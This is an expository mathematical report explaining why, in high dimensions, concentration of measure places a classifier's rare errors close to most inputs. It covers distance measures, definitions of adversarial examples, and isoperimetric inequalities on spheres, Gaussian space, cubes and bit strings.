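# The curse of dimensionality and adversarial perturbations: how small neighbourhoods of small sets come to fill high-dimensional space

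## Neighbourhoods, volume and adversarial examples: the basic notions

A digital colour image is a list of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, n numbers fix a point in a space of n dimensions. A thumbnail of 32×32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions, and a photograph of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition systems, is a point in 150,528. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every possible image of a given size lies inside the unit cube, the n-dimensional counterpart of a square with sides of length 1. An image classifier is a function that gives each point of the cube a label, such as "ox" or "traffic light", and so divides the cube into regions, one for each label.

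Neural network classifiers label most images correctly, but almost every image they get right is very close to another that they get wrong, and the two often look identical to the eye. Researchers call the misclassified image an adversarial example. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) describe the puzzle using two quantities, the probability that a random input is an error and the average distance from a random input to the nearest error. Both are small. They trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, about seven times as far.

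In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered through the space, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. A random real number is almost never rational, but there are always rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that the analogy doesn't explain why a network would form such pockets.

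A later line of work looks for an explanation of adversarial examples in the geometry of high-dimensional space, where a set can have tiny volume and still be close to nearly every point. No explanation is settled yet. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists the geometric account alongside several others, including the excessive linearity of networks and their brittleness on data unlike what they have seen. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the geometry as a warning, and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Assessing the geometric account requires a few definitions.

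### Distance

Researchers measure nearness with three distances. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The Hamming distance, often called "ℓ0" for images, is the number of coordinates that differ, regardless of how much.

The points (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4) in the plane are at ℓ2 distance 0.5, ℓ∞ distance 0.4 and Hamming distance 2. The points within a fixed ℓ2 distance of a centre form a disc, and those within a fixed ℓ∞ distance form a square. Those within Hamming distance 1 form a cross, because either coordinate can change by any amount while the other stays fixed. In three dimensions, the shapes become a ball, a cube and three lines crossing at the centre.

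For images, these distance measures correspond to different kinds of tampering. An ℓ∞ limit allows a faint change to every pixel, a Hamming limit allows drastic changes to a few pixels, and an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker choose how to spread a fixed total of squared change across the image.

### Measure, expansion and the concentration function

The measure, or mass, of a set is the probability that a random point falls in it, so it depends on how the point is drawn. Under the uniform distribution, a set's measure is its share of the volume, like a region's share of a country's area. Under the distribution that generates real data, it is more like the region's share of the population, and a city may hold half the people on a hundredth of the land. Much of the later argument depends on the difference between these two measures.

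The expansion of a set A, written A(ε), contains every point within distance ε of some point of A. If A is a disc with a radius of one kilometre, its expansion by one kilometre is a disc with twice the radius and four times the area. For a three-dimensional ball of the same radius, this expansion multiplies the volume by eight, and the factor doubles with each further dimension.

The concentration function α(ε) describes the space and not any one set in it. Consider every set A of measure at least one half, expand each by ε, and record how much of the space remains uncovered. The largest such remainder is α(ε):

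α(ε) = the supremum of 1 − μ(A(ε)), over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2,

where μ stands for measure. A globe of radius 1 makes this concrete, with distance taken along the surface. The northern hemisphere has measure one half. Expanding it by 0.1, some 640 kilometres on the Earth, adds a band south of the equator and brings the covered share to 55 per cent. No other set of half the globe's area does worse, so α(0.1) is 0.45. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions the same expansion leaves out less than a millionth, for reasons that the next section derives.

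These notions apply directly to classifiers. Let E be the error region, the set of inputs on which the classifier's label differs from the true one. The ordinary error rate is the measure of E. The robust risk at size ε is the probability that a change of size at most ε can turn a random input into an error. This is the measure of the expanded region E(ε), as *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) formulates it. We can therefore study attacks on neural networks by studying how fast E(ε) grows with ε.

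The definition concerns only whether an error exists nearby. Finding it is another matter, and may take more computation than an attacker has.

### What counts as a small change

Distances in a cube with sides of length 1 grow with the dimension n, so an ℓ2 distance of 10 is not as large as it sounds. Opposite corners are √n apart, which is 55 for the thumbnail and 388 for the larger photograph. Two points drawn uniformly at random lie about √(n/6) apart, which is 23 for the thumbnail and 158 for the photograph. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates adversarial examples with an ℓ2 limit of exactly 10 and adds that larger values are typical for larger images.

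So an ℓ2 distance means little until one compares it with √n. One can also state it per coordinate. The mean squared error between two images at distance ε is the average squared difference per colour value, ε²/n. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion to compare images of different resolutions. The square root of the mean squared error, ε/√n, gives the typical change to one value. If ε = 1 and the perturbation is spread evenly, each value in the thumbnail shifts by 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, but each value in the 224×224 photograph shifts by only two thirds of a step. If a theorem holds ε fixed while n grows, the typical change to each value shrinks towards zero.

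Szegedy and colleagues reported their results per pixel. For small networks with hidden layers trained on MNIST, a collection of 28×28 handwritten digits, the average change needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero was around 0.06, or 15 steps. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average over 64 adversarial images was 0.0065, less than two steps. The two cases differ in data and network as well as dimension, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

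An ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 224×224 photographs from ImageNet and sets the limit at 4/255, so no colour value may change by more than four steps on a 255-step scale. If every value changes by the full amount, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 6.

Other spaces have other natural units, which makes the theorems confusing to compare. On a sphere of radius 1, two random points lie about √2 apart in any high dimension, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes. Two random strings of n bits differ in about n/2 places. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that the same result can therefore involve perturbations of order 1/√n or of order √n, depending on whether typical distances are scaled to 1 or to n. A step of 1/√n on the sphere, a step of fixed length in the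 cube and a change of √n bits in a string are all roughly the same fraction of the typical distance, about 1/√n.

None of these distances measures what an image depicts. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple through a change of ℓ2 length 19, and showed random noise of the same length for comparison. That length is less than twice the limit in the illustration by Shafahi and colleagues. Small changes usually preserve an image's meaning, but the mathematics does not guarantee this.

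### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether meaning survives the change matters because researchers disagree, often silently, about what makes a nearby input count as adversarial. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the usage into three definitions. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, h for the classifier and c for the true label. All three definitions start from the classifier's output on the altered image, h(x′), and differ in what they compare it with:

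- error region: h(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the altered image;
- prediction change: h(x′) differs from h(x), the classifier's own earlier output;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original image.

These give different results on an image from Tramèr and colleagues, who turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. If the classifier correctly labelled the original as a 3, the results are as follows.

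| The altered image | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| still shows a 3, classifier outputs 5 | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial |
| now shows a 5, classifier outputs 5 | not adversarial | adversarial | adversarial |
| now shows a 5, classifier outputs 3 | adversarial | not adversarial | not adversarial |

The top row is the case most people have in mind, and all the definitions agree on it. In the middle row the classifier is correct, but two of the definitions still count the attack as a success. The bottom row shows a classifier mistake that only the error-region definition counts.

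Diochnos and colleagues give the conditions under which the three definitions agree. If small changes never alter the true label, an assumption they call truth proximity, then c(x′) equals c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the classifier also labels the original image correctly, the prediction-change definition coincides with them too. Both conditions roughly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

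At larger perturbation sizes, the two counts can disagree badly. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier that provably kept the correct label on 87 per cent of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered digits by hand, within that limit, so that most of them looked like different digits to people. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 12 per cent of the altered digits. It was therefore provably robust by the corrupted-instance count, even though the error-region count showed it to be wrong on most of the altered digits.

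The gap also appears without images. Diochnos and colleagues study rules on strings of random bits that output "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits, and the classifier wrongly requires those 10 and 90 others. The classifier outputs "no" almost always and is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. By their formula, changing its output takes 50 flipped bits on average, so it looks robust under the prediction-change definition. But an attacker can cause a mistake by setting the true rule's 10 bits to 1, which takes about five flips on average. The true answer becomes "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no".

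The choice of definition also decides whether a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples at all. Under the error-region definition it cannot: E is empty, and the expansion of an empty set is empty. Under the other two it can, because a perfect classifier must switch from "3" to "5" somewhere, and every 3 close to the switch counts against it. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) regards this as a foundational drawback of the corrupted-instance definition, while granting its practical advantage, which is that a tester needs to know only the label of the original image. (That paper calls the error-region definition "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance one "constant in the ball".)

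Benchmarks generally use the corrupted-instance definition because of its practical advantage. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), evaluations of robust classifiers normally report both clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy, measured under a standard automated attack. The attack counts as successful if the classifier's output differs from the original image's label, so robust accuracy estimates one minus the corrupted-instance risk. This estimate tends to be too high because an attack can miss errors that exist.

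What a theorem shows about adversarial examples depends on the definition it uses. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error region, so their conclusions apply only to classifiers that already make some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new output with the class from which the original image came. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify this as prediction change, but it is the corrupted-instance definition, and it lets the theorem cover perfect classifiers too. When a perfect classifier changes its output, however, the true label has also changed, so the theorem shows that the classes lie close together, not that the classifier made an error. Below, "robust risk" means the error-region version unless stated otherwise.

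### Two opposite uses of "concentration"

The literature uses "concentrated" for two properties with opposite consequences for robustness. Mahloujifar and colleagues call a space concentrated if every set of measure one half has nearly all of the space close to it, and they prove that classifiers on such spaces are vulnerable. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise writes of "highly-concentrated" data on which adversarial examples must exist. But Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call a distribution concentrated if nearly all its mass sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in this sense. Shafahi and colleagues also mean that the data crowd into a small volume when they say that adversarial examples exist provided the data are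 not too concentrated.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the clash by calling the crowded kind of distribution "localized", and this report follows the same convention. *Concentration of measure* is the property of a space in which α(ε) is close to zero even at small ε. *Localisation* is the property of a data distribution that puts nearly all its mass in a region of exponentially small volume. The two can occur together, as they do for data spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. The surface has zero volume in the surrounding space, so the data are as localised as possible, and concentration of measure holds on the surface itself.

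## How fast the neighbourhood of a small set grows

The unit sphere is still the easiest place to see how sets expand in high dimensions, and mathematicians worked out how they expand there decades before anyone trained an image classifier. In n dimensions, the sphere consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin, or equivalently all lists of n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. For n = 3 it is the surface of a globe.

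### Half of a sphere

We can call one coordinate of a random point on the sphere its height. The squares of the point's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. On the globe, this is 0.58. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.018, so a random point is almost always very close to the equator, the set of points with height zero. Any direction can serve as the height, so most of the sphere's mass lies near any other equator too. A typical point is near the equators for all 3,072 coordinates at once because all its coordinates are small.

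Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, gives a short proof of how thin the band around the equator is. It starts from a fact that goes back to Archimedes in the case of the globe. If one deletes two coordinates of a uniformly random point on the sphere, the remaining n − 2 coordinates form a uniformly random point in the solid unit ball of n − 2 dimensions. (On the globe only the height remains, and it is uniform between −1 and 1, so slices of equal thickness have equal area.)

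Suppose that the point lies at least h above or below the equator. The squares of all n coordinates sum to 1, and the squares of the height and one other coordinate sum to at least h², so the other n − 2 coordinates form a point within √(1 − h²) of the centre of their ball. The volume of a ball in m dimensions is proportional to the m-th power of its radius, so the probability of such a height is at most (1 − h²)^((n−2)/2).

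Half of this probability belongs to points above the equator. A point at angle ε above the equator has height sin ε, and 1 − sin²ε = cos²ε, so the share of the sphere more than ε above the equator is at most

½·(cos ε)^(n−2) ≤ ½·exp(−(n − 2)ε²/2).

This is also the share left uncovered when the southern hemisphere expands by ε. The exponent contains n, so the same expansion covers more of the sphere as the dimension rises. With an expansion of 0.1, the hemisphere covers 55 per cent of the globe, 61 per cent of the sphere in 10 dimensions, 84 per cent in 100 and 99.92 per cent in 1,000.

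According to *The Capacity of the Relay Channel* (2017), Paul Lévy proved in 1951 that a cap expands the least of all sets on the sphere with the same measure. A hemisphere is a cap of measure one half, so any other set of measure at least one half, whatever its shape, covers at least as much of the sphere when expanded by the same distance. The bound for the hemisphere is therefore also a bound on the concentration function α(ε).

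Shafahi and colleagues use the bound in a slightly different form. If A has measure at least one half, then

μ(A(ε)) ≥ 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where √(π/8) is about 0.63. At ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072 this leaves out at most 1 point in 7 million. The bound comes from a 1986 book by Milman and Schechtman, though the exponent there has n − 2 in place of n − 1. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, prove that the uncovered share is at most ½·exp(−nε²/2) whenever n is at least 3, which is stronger than both versions. All of these are convenient upper limits. The exact share for the hemisphere, from the integral that Aubrun and colleagues start with, is about 1 in 68 million.

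Lévy's inequality is hard to prove, but concentration on the sphere can be proved without it. Klartag points to a proof that uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality of 1887. In one form of that inequality, the midpoints between the points of one body and the points of another fill a volume at least as large as the geometric mean of the two bodies' volumes.

Take any set A on the sphere, and let B be the set of points more than ε from A in a straight line. Join every point of A to the centre of the sphere, and do the same for B. This gives two solid cones, and each cone's share of the solid ball equals the original set's share of the sphere. If two points on the sphere are more than ε apart, Pythagoras' theorem puts their midpoint less than √(1 − ε²/4) from the centre. For ε below √3, midpoints between points deeper inside the two cones also lie within that distance. All the midpoints therefore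 fit into a ball with a share of at most (1 − ε²/4)^(n/2) ≤ exp(−nε²/8) of the unit ball's volume. By Brunn–Minkowski, √(μ(A)·μ(B)) is no larger than this, and squaring gives

μ(B) ≤ exp(−nε²/4) / μ(A).

By this bound, the ε-neighbourhood of a half-sphere leaves out less than 1/1,000 of the sphere when ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072. The bound is much weaker than the one from Lévy's inequality, but it has the same exponential form and does not require A to have measure one half.

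If a set covers between a tenth and nine tenths of a high-dimensional sphere, the neighbourhoods of both the set and its complement grow quickly. Most of the sphere therefore lies within a distance of order 1/√n of the boundary between them, as Klartag observes. On an ordinary globe, by contrast, the region near a country's border is only a thin strip.

### Sets much smaller than half

The neatest formula for small sets comes from a different space, that of Gaussian vectors. Each vector has n coordinates drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These vectors can fall anywhere in n-dimensional space, but Ball (1997) explains in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* that they concentrate near a sphere, in a shell with a radius of about √n and a thickness of about 1.

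Write Φ(z) for the probability that a single standard normal number is below z, so that Φ(0) is one half and Φ(3) is 99.87 per cent. Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently Borell, proved in the 1970s that every set A in this space satisfies

μ(A(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + ε).

Half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut, grow most slowly here. If the cut is at a on the first axis, the half-space below it has measure Φ(a), and expanding it by ε moves the cut to a + ε. To use the inequality, one finds the half-space with the same measure as A, moves its cut by ε, and calculates the new measure, which is a lower bound on the measure of A expanded by ε.

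For a set of measure 10⁻⁹, the matching cut is at −6. Expanding the set by a distance of 6 covers at least half the space, and expanding it by 9 covers at least 99.87 per cent.

This formula does not contain the dimension n, but the length of a typical vector depends on n, and a move of 9 should be judged against that length. In three dimensions a typical vector is 1.7 long, so a move of 9 would cross the whole distribution more than twice and unsurprisingly reaches nearly everything. In 150,528 dimensions a typical vector is 388 long, and a move of 9 is 2.3 per cent of that. The table gives the greatest distance that could be needed for sets of various sizes.

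| Measure of the set | Move to cover half | Move to cover 99% | Second move as a share of √n, n = 3,072 | The same, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 7.1 | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 8.3 | 15.0% | 2.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21.3 | 23.6 | 42.6% | 6.1% |

The distance needed to cover half the space grows slowly as the set shrinks. For a very small set A, it is at most about √(2·ln(1/μ(A))). Making the set a million times smaller, from one thousandth of the space to one billionth, adds less than 3 to the distance.

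Ball gives a very short proof of a weaker bound, again by comparing pairs of points with their midpoints. The share of the space farther than ε from A is at most exp(−ε²/4)/μ(A). For a set of measure 10⁻⁹, this bound guarantees that at least 99 per cent of the space lies within a distance of 10.1, while the sharp inequality reduces that distance to 8.3.

Since Gaussian vectors lie close to a sphere of radius √n, dividing these distances by √n gives good approximations for the unit sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, a set with 1 per cent of the sphere covers 99 per cent of it after an expansion of about 0.084. A cap reaches the equator halfway through this expansion. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, where no two points are more than 3.14 apart, a cap with 1 per cent of the area must expand by 2.74 to cover 99 per cent. At the scale of the Earth, the two expansions are about 535 and 17,500 kilometres.

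### The same result for any concentrated space

Exact inequalities like Lévy's are rare because proving one requires identifying the set whose neighbourhood grows most slowly. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this requirement with an argument that needs only the concentration function α. It extends the conclusion from sets of measure one half to smaller sets in two steps.

Let A be a set whose measure is greater than α(b) for some distance b. The first step is to show that A(b) has measure above one half. Suppose it does not. Then the set S of all points outside A(b) has measure at least one half. By the definition of α, S(b) has measure at least 1 − α(b), which is more than 1 − μ(A). The measures of S(b) and A then add up to more than 1, so the two sets share a point x. Since x is in S(b), some point y of S lies within b of x. But x is also in A, so y belongs to A(b), which contradicts the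 definition of S.

The second step applies the definition of α once more. A(b) has measure above one half, so expanding it by a further b′ covers at least 1 − α(b′). Any point reached in this way is within b + b′ of A, hence

μ(A(b + b′)) ≥ 1 − α(b′).

On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, with the bound of Aubrun and colleagues for α, the first step requires b just over 0.05 for a set of measure 1 per cent. Another 0.05 brings the covered share to 99 per cent. The total distance from this more general argument is 0.101, about a fifth more than the 0.084 from the sharp calculation. The argument does not depend on what A is, so A may be a classifier's error region.

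The argument depends on the space. If a space consists of two small islands far apart, each with half of the total mass, then expanding one island by ε does not reach the other until ε is as large as the gap. For every smaller ε, α stays at one half, so no set of measure below one half qualifies for the first step. High dimension alone does not prevent this, since each island could have thousands of dimensions.

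Many familiar spaces are concentrated all the same. Mathematicians call a sequence of spaces of growing dimension a normal Lévy family if

α(b) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂·b²·n)

for two constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. Distances here are usually scaled so that a typical distance is about 1. Besides the sphere and Gaussian space, Mahloujifar and colleagues list the solid ball, the unit cube, the rotations of n-dimensional space and the possible orderings of n objects. They remark that natural examples seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. The cube and strings of symbols deserve a closer look because digital data take these forms.

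**The cube.** If one applies Φ to every coordinate of a Gaussian vector, the result is a uniformly random point in the unit cube. The slope of Φ is nowhere greater than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so this map shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Shafahi and colleagues use the map to carry the Gaussian inequality over to the cube. A set in the cube corresponds to a Gaussian set of the same measure, and a move of 2.5ε in Gaussian space becomes a move of at most ε in the cube. In the ℓ2 distance, therefore,

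vol(A(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(vol(A)) + √(2π)·ε).

A set with 1 per cent of the cube's volume covers 99 per cent of it after expanding by a distance of at most 1.86, whatever the dimension. A set with a billionth of the volume covers 99.87 per cent after expanding by 3.6. The typical distance between two random points grows with √n, so both expansions are small by comparison in high dimensions.

Which shape in the cube grows most slowly depends on how far it is expanded, and Shafahi and colleagues note that it also depends on the starting volume. An expansion by 0.1 takes the half of the cube whose first coordinate is at most ½ from 50 to 60 per cent of the volume. In high dimensions, the same expansion takes the diagonal half, where the coordinates average at most ½, to about 64 per cent. After an expansion by 0.5, however, the first half covers the whole cube, while the diagonal half covers about 96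 per cent.

The shape of the set matters far more for the ℓ∞ distance. If n = 3,072 and every coordinate can change by up to 0.03, the half cut across one axis grows from 50 to 53 per cent of the cube. It would grow by the same amount in any dimension, because only the first coordinate determines whether a point is in it. The diagonal half grows to cover all but less than a millionth of the cube, because 3,072 small changes add up. A general guarantee must also hold for the slow-growing half, so it is very weak for the ℓ∞ distance in the cube.

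**Strings.** Suppose that each of n coordinates is drawn independently, from any distribution and any alphabet, and that distance is the Hamming distance. Talagrand proved in 1995 that every set A in such a space satisfies

μ(A(b)) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ(A).

In a space with 3,072 coordinates, at least 99 per cent of the space lies within 169 coordinate changes (5.5 per cent of the coordinates) of any set of measure 1 per cent. With 150,528 coordinates, the number is 1,178 (0.8 per cent). The theorem assumes independent coordinates, so it does not cover photographs, where neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other.

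Mahloujifar and colleagues also bound the average distance to a set in such a space, and their proof takes only a few lines. It relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which concerns a quantity that depends on n independent coordinates and moves by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. The probability that such a quantity falls b or more below its average is at most exp(−2b²/n). The number of changes needed to get from a random string to the set A is a quantity of this kind. Call its average a. For strings already in A the number is zero, which is a below the average, so μ(A) can be at most exp(−2a²/n). Rearranging gives

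a ≤ √(n·ln(1/μ(A))/2).

For a set of measure 1 per cent among strings of 3,072 coordinates, the average distance from a string to the set is at most 84 changes. Only a smaller set can be further than this from most strings.

### Compact sets and scattered sets

All of these inequalities give the least that a set can grow. The sets that grow most slowly for their size are caps on the sphere, half-spaces in Gaussian space and Hamming balls among strings of bits. A Hamming ball consists of all strings within a given number of bit flips of one central string. Harper proved the result for Hamming balls in 1966, and *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) describes it as a discrete counterpart of the Gaussian inequality.

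Scattered sets can grow much faster. A clear example is the Hamming code, a set of strings that engineers use to correct errors in transmitted data. We number the positions in a 1,023-bit string from 1 to 1,023 and write each number with ten binary digits. To compute the string's checksum, we list the numbers of the positions where it has a 1. Each of the checksum's ten digits is 1 if an odd number of the listed numbers have a 1 in that place, and 0 otherwise. The Hamming code contains the 1,023-bit strings whose checksum is zero.

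There are 1,024 possible checksums, all equally common, so the code contains 1/1,024 of all strings. But every string is at most one flip away from the code. If a string's checksum is 345, flipping the bit at position 345 changes the checksum by 345 and brings it to zero. With three bits, the code is just 000 and 111, and every other string is one flip from one of them.

A Hamming ball that holds the same share of the strings grows much more slowly. If it is centred on the string of 1,023 zeros, it contains the strings with at most about 462 ones. A random string has 511.5 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so the ball needs about 50 flips to cover half of all strings and about 100 to cover nearly all. Two sets of equal measure can therefore differ about a hundredfold in how far they must expand to cover nearly all of the space.

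A set can grow quickly without the careful design of the Hamming code. If 1/1,024 of the strings are chosen at random, the probability that neither a given string nor any of its 1,023 one-flip neighbours is in the set is about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of all strings are within one flip of the set. More than 500,000 strings are within two flips of any given string, so the share of strings farther than that from the set is only around 10⁻²²².

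Few sets of bit strings grow slowly. Przykucki and Roberts (2018), in *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube*, prove a converse to Harper's theorem. They show that if one bit flip enlarges a set by nearly the least possible amount, the set must be very close to a Hamming ball. *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a slightly wider class of ball-like sets. These results cover only growth close to the minimum, so a set that grows moderately slowly could have many other shapes. They do imply that a set of bit strings is hardest for an attacker to reach when it is close to a Hamming ball.

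### Where the guarantee ends

The growth of balls can give a misleading impression of how quickly small sets fill the space, because a tiny volume can grow by a huge factor and remain negligible. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1 per cent multiplies its volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², about 19 trillion. But a ball of radius 0.1 at the centre of the unit cube holds about 10⁻⁶⁵³⁸ of the cube's volume, and after growing by 1 per cent it still holds only about 10⁻⁶⁵²⁴.

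As the ball keeps growing, its share of the cube's volume stays negligible for most of the distance, then rises quickly to nearly all of it. A random point in this cube is about 16 from the centre, and this distance varies very little from point to point. A ball of radius 15 contains practically none of the volume, while one of radius 15.7 contains 1 per cent, one of radius 16 contains half, and one of radius 16.3 contains 99 per cent. The growth from 1 to 99 per cent therefore takes a distance of 0.6, well within the 1.86 that the cube inequality allows, whereas reaching 1 per cent from a radius of 0.1 takes more than 15. Concentration of measure guarantees that the last part of the growth is short for every set, but this guarantee does not cover the earlier part, which depends on how small the set was at the start.

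*Information Constrained Optimal Transport* (2020) considers subsets of the sphere whose measure shrinks exponentially with the dimension n, roughly as (sin θ)ⁿ for some angle θ. This is about the measure of a cap that extends θ from its centre. Expanding any set of this measure by slightly more than π/2 − θ covers nearly the whole sphere. A cap needs an expansion of at least π/2 − θ, because that is the distance from its edge to the equator.

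In 3,072 dimensions, a cap that extends 60 degrees from its centre covers about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ of the sphere and must expand by 30 degrees (0.52 radians) to cover half of it. A cap that extends 30 degrees covers about 10⁻⁹²⁷ and must expand by 60 degrees. These expansions are large, since two random points on the sphere are almost exactly 90 degrees apart, and they do not shrink as the dimension n grows if the cap's angle stays fixed. By contrast, a set that covers a billionth of the sphere needs to expand by only about 6 degrees to cover half of it, and this angle does shrink as n grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that in any normal Lévy family, the required distance tends to zero as long as the set's measure shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n.

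For a set of measure zero, the inequalities guarantee nothing until the expansion reaches 90 degrees, which is how far a single point must be expanded to cover half the sphere. Other sets of measure zero come close to every point. Ball builds one by choosing points on the sphere one after another, each at least a distance δ from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. The caps of radius δ/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and each has a measure of at least (δ/4)ⁿ, so the process stops after at most (4/δ)ⁿ points. Every point of the sphere then lies within δ of a chosen one, since otherwise another point would fit. With δ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the construction may need as many as 10⁴⁹²² points, but the set is still finite and so has measure zero, and expanding it by 0.1 covers the entire sphere.

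## Why rare errors lie close to most inputs

A classifier's error region is a set of inputs, so the inequalities for small sets apply to it. If inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of them, then 99 per cent of all inputs lie within about 0.084 of an error, measured along the surface, whereas two random inputs are about 1.57 apart. The calculation uses only the error rate, so it holds for a neural network or a decision tree, however carefully it was trained.

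The argument has three premises:

1. Inputs come from a concentrated space.
2. The error region has a measure δ that is not vanishingly small.
3. The distance in which the space is concentrated is the distance that limits the attacker.

If all of them hold, most inputs lie a short distance from an error.

### The error-region theorem

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved this for concentrated spaces in general, using the two-step expansion described earlier. In a normal Lévy family with constants k₁ and k₂, the robust risk is at least 1 − γ once the attacker can move an input by more than

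√(ln(k₁/δ)/(k₂n)) + √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)).

(The printed theorem puts both logarithms under one square root, but the proof adds two separate roots, as here.) The first term depends on how rare the errors are, and the second on the share γ of inputs that may lie farther than this distance from any error. The bound depends on the error rate only through the square root of a logarithm, so the dimension n has a far stronger effect.

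For example, if the error rate on the sphere is 1 in n², where n is the number of dimensions, then in 3,072 dimensions about one input in 9 million is an error, and 99 per cent of inputs lie within 0.15 of one. In 150,528 dimensions, errors are 2,400 times rarer, at one in 23 billion, but 99 per cent of inputs lie within 0.025 of one, a sixth of the previous distance.

If the error rate stays fixed as n grows, the required distance shrinks like 1/√n. If the error rate falls like some power of 1/n (written 1/poly(n)), the distance shrinks like √(ln n/n). For strings under the Hamming distance, where typical distances are of order n, changing about √n of the n symbols, up to a logarithmic factor, is therefore enough to reach errors this rare.

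The guarantee depends on how distance is measured. In the unit cube, it holds for the ℓ2 distance but not for an attacker who may change every colour value by at most 0.03. If the classifier errs exactly when the first colour value is below 0.01, the error region fills 1 per cent of the cube, and this attacker can reach it from only 4 per cent of the cube, whatever the dimension.

The theorem also doesn't specify what the nearest error depicts. If all of a classifier's mistakes are mislabelled 5s, the theorem implies that most 3s lie near a mislabelled 5, but few people would call that an attack on the 3s. Applying the theorem to each class separately avoids this problem. If the 3s by themselves form a concentrated space and the classifier mislabels some of them, then most 3s lie close to a mislabelled 3.

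### Events other than errors

The proof does not require E to be a set of errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E can be any unwanted event that depends on the input, the classifier and the true labels. For example, E could be the set of inputs that a classifier labels "ambulance", rightly or wrongly. If this set has measure 0.001 on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, 99 per cent of inputs lie within about 0.098 of it.

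Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same geometry to compare targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label, with attacks in which any wrong label will do. They show that a targeted attack needs only a limited extra distance, provided that the target label's share of the space is not too small, and that this extra distance becomes negligible as the dimension grows.

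The same argument applies when the event is a correct answer. A classifier with an error rate of 1 per cent is right on more than half the space, so nearly every input is close to a correctly labelled one. In 3,072 dimensions, at most 27 inputs in a million are further than 0.08 from a correctly labelled input. The classifier gets 10,000 inputs in a million wrong, so more than 99 per cent of its errors lie within 0.08 of an input it labels correctly. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that nearly all of an accurate classifier's errors on the sphere are adversarial examples for some nearby input, including errors that no attacker has produced.

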